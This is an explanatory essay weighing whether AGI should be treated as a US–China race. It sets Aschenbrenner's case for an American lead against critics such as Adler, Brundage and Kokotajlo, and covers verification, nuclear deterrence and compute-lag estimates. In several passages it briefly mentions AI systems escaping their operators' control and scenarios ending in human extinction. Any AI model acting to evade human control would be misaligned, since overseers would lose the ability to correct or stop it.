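# Former AI lab staff against treating AGI as a US–China race

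## The race argument and the former lab staff who dispute it

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial general intelligence. Since 2024, several influential writers have argued that the US must get there before China does. A smaller group, mostly former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has answered that getting there first would settle much less than these writers think and that hurrying makes the technology more dangerous. The dispute affects decisions about how fast American companies should build, which chips they may sell abroad, how closely the government should guard their research, and whether Washington should try to negotiate limits with Beijing.

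Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every task. Building either takes a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems and the calculations those chips perform. The US government exploits this dependence through export controls that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

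Race framing is the view that the US and China are competing to reach AGI, that the first to reach it wins, and that speed therefore matters more than anything else. On this view, a country that does not race cannot win, and the loser can expect domination at best and destruction in a one-sided war at worst. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, summarises the argument this way and rejects every step of it.

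### Aschenbrenner's case, step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the fullest version of the argument on 4 June 2024 in a 165-page series of essays, "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead". OpenAI had fired him that April. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak of sensitive information. Within three weeks of the series' publication, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) had summarized it for a general audience as a numbered list of claims.

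He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, and an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counted such financial incentives among the reasons to examine his claims closely. The warning is fair. But someone who sincerely expected AGI within a few years would probably invest in it too, so the fund is weak evidence either way, and the argument has to stand on its premises. Drawn together from several chapters, they run as follows:

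1. AGI is near, and superintelligence will follow soon after it.
2. Whoever leads in superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival.
3. China can compete.
4. A Chinese win would be far worse than an American one.
5. A healthy lead buys time to make the technology safe.
6. So the US must speed up and secure its laboratories.

The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his forecast. "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible", he wrote at the start of *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first numbered chapter, and he reached the date by extending trends. In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, he saw a rise from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student. Compute for leading models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were contributing a similar gain, for a combined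 increase of about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He then added what he called "unhobbling", the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out tasks, and expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027. An unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his threshold for AGI as the point at which AI could take over remote jobs completely.

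A feedback loop leads from there to superintelligence. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner imagined hundreds of millions of AGIs doing AI research and compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude, so he was predicting a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within about twelve months. Writers on AI use the term "intelligence explosion" for very rapid progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

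Lawfare found several "leaps of faith" in the forecast and judged 2027 too early, but said none of the obstacles was inherently unsolvable. In his closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner called the scenario the single most likely one, with very large error bars, and said he expected to have got important parts wrong. The exact year matters less to the race argument than the speed of the intelligence explosion. If AI speeds up AI research only modestly, a country six months behind is using slightly older systems, but if a decade of progress fits into one year, six months could separate human-level AI from something vastly stronger.

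Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, he wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army, which had dug in, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He reasons that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, while robot factories produced enormous numbers of drones and interceptors. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might therefore be worth as much as the coalition's advantage over Iraq, and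 a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

China, unlike Iraq in 1991, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner saw this difficulty and claimed that the leader could disarm even a nuclear power before it fired. In his account, better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage its forces, and mass-produced missile defences would intercept any remaining missiles. The Gulf War shows what a wide technological gap does on a conventional battlefield, but not whether a government would risk its cities on untried means of disarming a nuclear rival. For missile defence, he also cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel, the US and their allies intercepted a reported 99 per cent. That is a closer precedent, but those missiles carried no nuclear warheads, and if they had, the remaining one per cent could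 have destroyed cities. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow these developments.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could compete, although many people in the field thought export controls had crippled Chinese AI and he ranked the best Chinese models with America's second tier. He saw a clear path for Beijing: "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". China had shown that it could manufacture 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a widely used American AI chip. He estimated that Huawei's version delivered two to three times less performance per dollar, but thought a determined state could pay the difference, especially since chips make up only 50 to 60 per cent of a data centre's cost. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire US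 has.

The other half of the path was theft, which worried him more. In *Lock Down the Labs* he distinguished model weights from algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a finished AI system, so anyone who copies the file has the system. Algorithmic secrets are the methods for building it, some of which a researcher could pass on in a short conversation. He estimated that export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold, whereas America's lead in algorithms could soon be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in compute, and American laboratories were barely guarding it. He thought Google DeepMind's security was perhaps the best in the industry, but by his account the company had rated itself at level 0 on its own scale. On that scale, he wrote, a company would need level 3 to hold off North Korea and level 4 to have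 any chance against the most capable states. He predicted that, without a change of course, American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026 if counted from publication.

Aschenbrenner writes bluntly in *Parting Thoughts*, "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." *The Free World Must Prevail* explains why, and its argument rests more on the permanence of power than on national loyalty. Past dictators had to rely on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup. A ruler with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines, watch every citizen, and detect disloyalty with near-perfect lie detectors, which would remove almost every threat that has ended past dictatorships. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy because he does not know which values are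 right, American ones included, and wants a system that can notice and correct its errors. He also admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions, but he argues that the party's record, from mass killing under Mao to the camps for Uyghurs, makes it reckless to find out.

The same argument should worry Americans about their own government, since machine soldiers would obey an American president just as well. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this. He expects anyone with such power to be terribly tempted to use it, and he puts his hope in the constitutional checks of the American founders.

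The race argument includes a premise about safety, which people who dismiss the argument as plain nationalism tend to overlook. Aschenbrenner takes seriously both loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built, and misuse, which is deliberate harm done with AI, such as making new biological weapons. He expects both dangers to peak during the intelligence explosion. Developers may then have to slow down, perhaps by six months, or move a large share of their compute to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their builders intend. A country with a two-year lead could take those six months and still be eighteen months ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would fall behind. Aschenbrenner says the leader can "cash in" part of its lead to improve safety. On this view, the most dangerous situation is a close race in which neither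 side dares to pause.

He considered whether both sides could agree to slow down together, but called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any two governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand the advantage of being first. Each could secretly start a crash programme, and each would suspect the other of having done so. He contrasted this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more gained little. With AI, a side that gained a few months by cheating might gain everything. He therefore proposed that the US offer China a bargain only once it is clear that the US will win. The US would guarantee non-interference and share the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous systems.

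This is somewhat at odds with Aschenbrenner's claim about decisive advantage. The more a few months are worth, the harder it is for any leader to give up six of them voluntarily, and nothing in his argument obliges the leader to do so. He relies on a large lead to solve this problem, so his whole case for safety depends on America gaining a lead of about two years and keeping it.

He therefore wants the US to expand its electricity supply rapidly and to build the largest data centres at home instead of in Gulf dictatorships. He also wants security measures that would slow research, with data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, vetted staff under constant monitoring, and several people's approval required before any code runs. Even if a laboratory lost a tenth of its speed this way, he argues, it would serve the country better than one that kept its pace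 and let China copy the results. He thinks private companies could not reach this standard alone. On the contents page, reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article*, he predicts that the government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and once worked at OpenAI, proposed a related strategy in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called it an "entente", after the alliances of the early twentieth century. A coalition of democracies would keep the lead in powerful AI and use it to bargain with everyone else from a position of strength. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wrote a sequel to the essay in January 2026.

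Aschenbrenner had already made much of this argument. He too writes of an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead, and he ends with an offer to the losing side. He differs from Amodei in emphasis, giving allies a mostly supporting role. He wants the US to lead and its government to take charge of security, with the offer made only once the outcome is beyond doubt. In Amodei's entente, the coalition is the main actor and uses its lead to gain a strong bargaining position. Amodei also heads a company that is building the technology, so any policy that favours fast American development benefits his firm. Aschenbrenner has a similar stake through his investment fund.

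Critics have tended to treat the two versions as one. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy was gaining ground among national security officials and technologists. He said that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, also used the word "entente", and that others privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He thought it flawed even on purely American terms. A hostile reviewer in Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, said Amodei's worldview divided countries simplistically into good democracies and bad autocracies. The entente appeals to people who fear AI because they hope a secure coalition could take the time to be careful, which neither description quite captures. That hope is also Aschenbrenner's safety premise, and it depends on the same large and lasting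 lead.

### Former colleagues on the other side

The three former OpenAI employees who have done most to dispute the race argument worked there in the same years as Aschenbrenner and, like him, came away convinced that very powerful AI may be close. On that point, their view is closer to his than the Lawfare analyst's is. Working at OpenAI gives all four former employees some authority on how fast AI systems improve and how labs behave under pressure, but no special insight into what the Chinese leadership wants, and much of the disagreement is about that.

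Steven Adler was a researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and left in November 2024. His main text on China is *Contain and Verify* (2025), the short version of a longer essay. He disputes the assumption that reaching AGI first would give the leader a decisive advantage. A China that arrived second could still build systems capable of grave harm to the US, so the contest would continue. He does not tell Americans to stop competing. Replying to a reader's comment, he said that people set on racing should at least recognise what ending the competition would take, and that the things they would need for a real victory could also help the two countries avoid the race. He agrees with Aschenbrenner that China might give way only to a truly dominant American lead, but thinks such a lead is far from assured.

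Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. His last post was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, according to AI Frontiers' *Miles Brundage*. He wrote his main text on the subject, *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), with Grace Werner, who is not known to be a former lab employee. Her biography, AI Frontiers' *Grace Werner*, describes her as an independent researcher on the geopolitics of advanced AI and lists no post at an AI company.

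Brundage and Werner accept that China can compete but use that point to argue against Aschenbrenner's conclusion. If China has the engineers and will eventually have the compute, they argue, American haste and export controls can delay a powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it. In his newsletter post *New Article with Grace Werner*, Brundage described the thesis as "the impossibility of an AGI monopoly". This weakens the safety premise most, because a lead that keeps shrinking is hard to hold in reserve for later. They add that a US which appears to threaten the CCP's hold on power may push Beijing into the race it fears. They criticize Amodei by name and attribute to him the goal of a world where only the US has very advanced AI. That goal is narrower than a coalition of democracies, but the objection also applies to a coalition that means to keep China out for good.

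These critics mostly don't dispute Aschenbrenner's view that a Chinese win would be worse than an American one. Brundage and Werner want the US to keep leading in AI and to compete hard while it negotiates over shared dangers. Adler treats Chinese systems that could interfere with American nuclear command as a serious threat. The critics doubt that racing would bring about the outcome Aschenbrenner wants, so a reader can share all of his alarm about the CCP and still find their objections persuasive.

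Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the month the company fired Aschenbrenner. He now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which unchecked AI progress ends in human extinction. If anything, he is more convinced than the others that AGI is near. In an interview recorded in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he argued that superintelligence was probably only a few years away. His main text on the US and China, "AI 2040: Plan A", came out the same month, written with five co-authors according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group presents it in its announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, as a recommendation and not a prediction. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

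Kokotajlo rejects Aschenbrenner's dismissal of a treaty, the part of the safety premise that Aschenbrenner defended with the least patience. Both men think that developers will need time in the middle of an intelligence explosion to keep their systems under control. Aschenbrenner would get that time from an American lead of a couple of years and negotiate afterwards, while Kokotajlo would negotiate first and get a decade. Kokotajlo therefore has to show that each government could catch the other cheating before the cheater won the race, which Aschenbrenner thought impossible.

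## Whether reaching AGI first would settle the contest

In "Contain and verify", published on 22 May 2025, Adler asks what happens next if the US builds powerful AI before China, and even does so safely. He says he thought about this question all the time while he worked at OpenAI. China would still have its engineers, data centres and reasons to carry on, so it could build a comparable system later.

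Adler sees no finish line in the competition over AI. In an ordinary race, the first runner to cross the line has won, whatever the others do afterwards. *The Bitter Lessons*, an essay on US–China competition in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly contrasts the AI competition with the space race, which had the clear objective of landing people on the Moon.

Tegmark's essay on the entente, *The Hopium Wars*, calls the contest a "suicide race" that both countries lose if either finishes, because developers are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it. Adler's argument, by contrast, applies even if the first American AGI does exactly what its makers want.

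### Why a better American system would not be enough

Adler's main example is AI that can disrupt nuclear command and control, the network of sensors, bunkers and communications links through which a president learns of an attack and orders a response. He argues that a Chinese system that could disrupt the American network just a small percentage of the time would be a serious problem, even if an American system could disrupt China's more reliably.

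Being able to cut off Chinese commanders' communications would not keep American communications working. It might deter Beijing from a deliberate attack, through fear of retaliation, but it would offer little protection against an AI system that its operators have lost control of, or against a government that believes it is about to lose everything anyway.

Many attempts at disruption can also make at least one success likely, even if each is unlikely to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 50 independent attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

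Real attempts would not be independent, because a defender who noticed the early ones would fix the weakness. A government also could not safely try 50 times. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed by 80,000 Hours in March 2026 with the former White House official Nikita Lalwani, said that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command could trigger a spiral of escalation. The calculation better describes a long period in which several dangerous Chinese capabilities each carry a small risk.

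A lead in AI might give the United States better defences, which would reduce the threat. If they cut the odds in the illustration from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would fall to just under 10 per cent. Adler is right that a stronger American weapon leaves the danger in place, but his example doesn't show how much the danger would fall with better defences.

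He concludes that a good outcome for the US might require containment, which means stopping China from ever reaching certain AI capabilities. Reaching a capability first doesn't stop a rival from reaching it later. China also has an interest in containment, because there are kinds of AI it wants the US never to build.

### Proving that the other side has stopped

Containment works only if each government knows what the other is doing. Adler therefore adds that China must give up the pursuit of powerful AI in a way that the US can confirm. Without that assurance, China might eventually overtake the US or lose control of its own system in the rush to catch up. Adler called methods for confirming that a country is not building AGI "very understudied". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later proposed a US–China agreement based largely on such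 checks.

His second claim is that such checks could also help the two countries slow or avoid the race before anyone has won.

Whether verification would work depends on what each side wants. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so it would race ahead even with proof that its rival had stopped. In a trust dilemma, both would rather hold back together, and each races only if it expects the other to. They think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous for everyone. If they are right, verification could change the outcome. Aschenbrenner describes something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government is tempted to cheat for an enormous prize.

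Even with a workable method of inspection, China would also have to let inspectors in. A dominant US might force China to accept inspectors whom an undefeated China would turn away. Inspections before the race was over would also have to catch cheating sooner. If the two countries were level, a few months of hidden work might be decisive, whereas a leader several years ahead could find out late and still be ahead. Adler's second claim is therefore convincing about the technology of inspection but less so about the politics.

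### What it would take to disarm China

A defender of racing can answer that Adler leaves out what the US could do before China builds its own superintelligence. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, the US could halt the Chinese programme by force or sabotage, or threaten to, and being first would then settle the contest.

China's nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to settling the contest by reaching AGI first. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner won't rule the world, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities can refuse to surrender. The paper also argues that if AGI threatens deterrence, nuclear states will take desperate measures to preserve it, such as giving more people launch authority or rigging their weapons to fire automatically, which would endanger everyone,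 including the winner.

Deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack. Lalwani described three ways to defeat it. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the command network so that no order to fire gets through, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever remained. Each is extremely hard:

- Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.
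- China also carries missiles on trucks, which it can conceal under netting and in tunnels or surround with decoys.
- Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.
- Winter-Levy said the US was discussing a missile defence costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

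The attacker also has to succeed everywhere at once, so the arithmetic that made Adler's small threat serious now lowers the attacker's odds. In another invented example, an attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons would have only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. On average, three would survive.

Some strategists think an attacker could accept leaving its opponent with a few missiles. Winter-Levy described a long-standing school of American policy, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AI lead that left China with only a handful of missiles would make American threats more believable. But the president would still have to decide that the goal was worth losing two cities.

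Pimpale (2026) makes a more ambitious case for the decisive advantage in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that disarming a rival has always been physically possible but ruinously expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. The leading country could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that this would reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, weakening the taboo against launching one.

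His figures don't quite support the reversal he predicts. He supposes that a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, which makes missile defence a losing strategy. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same cost as the missile. The $100,000 interceptor in his example of successful defence would require a hundredfold saving.

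The company accounts he cites suggest an even smaller saving. At two American launch firms, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale also expects components to get cheaper. He gives the example of star trackers, satellite instruments that can sell for over $100,000 although their parts may cost only a few thousand. That makes a tenfold saving conceivable, but costs would have to fall throughout the supply chain. He could fairly reply that a country made much richer by AI might outspend its rival.

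Cheap countermeasures remain a problem for him, because a country needn't match American AI to build decoys, cover its roads with netting or make its launchers drive faster. AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND scholar Edward Geist's view that AI could become a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection.

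### How fast the lead would have to grow

Winter-Levy argued that the problem comes down to how quickly a leader turns AI progress into military advantage and how quickly its rivals adapt. The leader can gain a temporary opportunity to attack only if it moves faster than they adapt. During the Cold War, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter, but it never became good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

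A very fast intelligence explosion would favour the leader. An American system might suddenly learn to find submarines in data the US had already collected, and China might not know that anything had changed. This scenario best supports the race argument, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani conceded that a fast takeoff could change their conclusions.

Even then, a president would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons, relying on a system that nobody could test in advance. The US was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. American leaders might feel differently about superintelligence, but that precedent counts against assuming that a country with a decisive advantage would use it.

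Pimpale's programme would move more slowly. China would see the satellites and interceptors going up and would have years to respond. If Chinese developers reached comparable AI a year or two after the Americans, the American cost advantage could disappear before the system was finished, unless AI sped up construction as much as it sped up research. To settle the contest this way, the US would have to reach AGI first and stay far ahead throughout a long military build-up.

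### Sabotage without a nuclear strike

The US might be able to stop China's AI programme without disarming China. It could corrupt training runs, cut power to data centres, or steal and spoil research. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough, which is why American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. China's nuclear weapons might not deter sabotage for the same reason, since few governments would start a nuclear war over a ruined training run.

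This is probably the most practical form of the race argument. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney mainly examines what China might do to the US, but says that similar dynamics could apply with the roles reversed. The compute used for advanced AI is fairly easy to damage because it is highly centralised, but a country under attack could move its data centres underground or spread its training across many sites.

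Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays the other side by at least six months. If the US were ahead and relied on such delays, it would have to keep causing them for as long as China kept trying, and it would have to know where every serious Chinese project was. The US can use force without China's consent, but it would still need the knowledge that Adler wants from verification. Spying with superintelligent AI might provide that knowledge, in which case the US could contain China without a treaty. Without that knowledge, the US could keep bombing or hacking the projects it knew about while another continued undetected.

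Economic pressure looks less promising. Winter-Levy pointed out that the combined economy of the US and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they still can't make it concede on matters it considers vital.

### The risk of war before the lead is decisive

China could act before the US finished. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American superintelligence would leave them powerless, their best chance to prevent it would come early, while American systems were still vulnerable. Pimpale himself writes that once the gap is large enough, the leader has already trained the AI that matters, so a country that has fallen behind must act before then. He expects governments that foresee the danger to build more warheads, give themselves less time to decide whether to fire, and consider attacks on the AI and chip industries behind their rival's advantage.

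Delaney roughly estimated a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost completely disempowered. If it does, he put the chance that it will sabotage or attack American AI development enough to delay it by six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the US will then back down to avoid risking a world war also at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that Chinese action holds the US back. They also imply about a 17 per cent chance, which Delaney does not calculate, that China attacks and the US refuses to back down. That outcome need not mean nuclear war, and the inputs are one analyst's guesses, but anyone who relies on a decisive advantage has to account for a risk of that kind.

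Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons why a preventive war may be less likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They may doubt that an attack would end the other side's programme, and they would have to risk nuclear war over research that looked harmless. But the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would become more likely if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the US and China could already end up fighting.

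A takeoff that lasted only weeks might avoid this danger by finishing before China understood it. Delaney thinks one lasting months to years is more likely to give China time to notice and respond, and if progress is slower still, the US may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence is militarily decisive and governments know it. They think war and loss of control are most likely under those same conditions.

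### Whether China would ever yield

One reader who commented on Adler's essay could think of no reason why China would yield. Adler answered that the two countries might instead agree to develop powerful AI only through an international collaboration, so that each would give up only building it alone. Beijing would find that easier to accept, but it would also require Americans to share the technology with the government that Aschenbrenner most wants to keep it from. Adler's brief reply did not explain how they could do so safely.

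Another reader objected that a real commitment to stop superintelligence would eventually have to bind everyone on Earth. Adler asked why the reader assumed he disagreed, so he seems to accept that a US–China agreement would only be a first step.

Delaney's essay contains a better answer to the first reader, which is that China also has something to gain. He argues that if Beijing fears American superintelligence enough to sabotage it, China will probably also accept limits on its own work in return for an American slowdown. China would have much less reason to yield after an American victory, because it would have to trust a country strong enough to break any promise. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on that trust, because the US would make its offer only once it was clearly going to win.

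Washington might also refuse. Pimpale argues that a leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the weaker side. NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, suspects that China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. Both objections are weaker if the leader fears losing control of its own AI or being attacked before its advantage is secure, because a treaty would then protect the leader too. They are much stronger if the leader thinks it can win safely and soon.

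Adler concedes a lot to the hawks when he says that China might yield only to a truly dominant American lead. American strength may then be necessary for the outcome he wants, which justifies some effort to stay ahead. The concession also casts doubt on his second claim, because verification methods can't prevent a race if China will accept them only after losing it.

The concession does not extend to the race framing, though. A country could reach AGI a few months before its rival without having a dominant lead, and even a lead that persuades China to negotiate still has to produce an agreement that the US can check. Adler's argument is strongest against politicians and executives who talk as if arriving first were enough. Aschenbrenner was counting on a lead of about two years, so to refute his version, Adler has to show that the US is unlikely to get such a lead or to keep it long enough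 to use it.

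## Whether an American lead can last

Aschenbrenner's plan needs the US to stay about two years ahead. Brundage and Werner argue that an American monopoly is impossible, partly because China has the engineers and will eventually have the compute. In their April 2025 essay, they also wrote that Chinese models already matched the best American ones within months, and that the gap was shrinking. They said export controls had slowed China but had also pushed its researchers to get more out of each chip. If Beijing came to see AI as vital to the party's survival, they argued, it could build a data centre drawing 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the US could. They added that the US could not count on scaling forever, because ten times the compute brings much less than ten times the performance.

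Brundage and Werner concluded that China would have "very powerful AI capabilities, even if they do not equal American AI capabilities". Evidence that China is still behind doesn't refute this, because they claim only that its AI will be powerful. As Adler argues, powerful Chinese AI is dangerous even if America's is better. The gap would still matter in a war between the two countries, because each side's AI would be working against the other's. The size of the gap matters much more to Aschenbrenner, who needs the American lead to be large enough that the US can give up part of it to work on safety.

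### How a lead in compute becomes a lead in time

Researchers who train models of different sizes find that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Some error will always remain, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The rest, called the reducible error, roughly follows a power law: it is proportional to compute raised to a fixed negative power. If that power were −0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the reducible error by about 11 per cent, and halving it would take about a million times the compute.

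An 11 per cent cut can still be valuable, since a slightly better predictor may succeed at tasks the previous one failed. The curve also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brundage and Werner draw. Diminishing returns make a lead harder to widen but don't close it, because a laboratory that keeps ten times its rival's compute also keeps its reducible error 11 per cent lower, however large both grow.

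As its compute grows, the follower eventually reaches the level the leader has today. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the lag in years is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For example, if the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 years, behind. If better algorithms add a threefold gain each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the lag falls to about ten months.

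| American compute advantage | Lag from compute alone (fivefold yearly growth) | Lag with shared algorithmic gains (fifteenfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 21 months | 12 months |
| 50 times | 29 months | 17 months |

These figures are illustrations. Both growth rates are uncertain, especially the algorithmic one, because nobody can measure it directly. A tenfold deficit would last about 15 months if compute grew threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency twofold, but just under nine months if both grew fivefold.

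The right-hand column applies if Chinese laboratories get each new method as soon as American ones do, and the middle column would apply if Chinese methods were always as far behind as Chinese models. If American laboratories had sixteen times China's compute, keeping their methods secret would therefore add about eight months to their lead, which is a good argument for the tighter security Aschenbrenner wants. Without that secrecy, a two-year lead would require 225 times China's compute.

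### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation whose Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2025, when the data end, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 9.4-point gap equalled about eight months of American progress.

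Several 2026 measurements of the gap are shorter. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a useful proxy for China's lag, though the two categories aren't identical. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It warned against extending the result to other skills.

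In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated the same DeepSeek model less highly, putting it about eight months behind the frontier on a broader set of tests. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. The headline was an overstatement, because Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking when AISI and CAISI tested it together, according to The Decoder. That comparison is limited too, since CAISI based Kimi's overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

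The lowest estimates come from people who think the race is nearly over or was never worth running. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months in spring 2026. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure, around 3 per cent, in October. But these percentages don't measure time, and on a test that every strong model nearly passes, a three-point lead may represent many months of work.

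Estimates of the lag in months can differ because companies release models in jumps. An analyst writing as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Comparing it with the American model just above it gives a different lag from comparing it with the one just below, and fitting smooth lines to both countries' results gives yet another. Release dates also leave out work that companies haven't made public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

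Most of these figures fall between four and nine months, and they don't form a steady trend. ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* that the gap fell from 18 months after ChatGPT's release to nine, rose to 12, and then fell to about six in the summer of 2026. It may be growing again. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that it could reach nine months. Brundage and Werner were right that China would keep following within months. Their suggestion that the gap only shrinks has held up less well, but nobody measuring it in 2026 found a gap close to two years.

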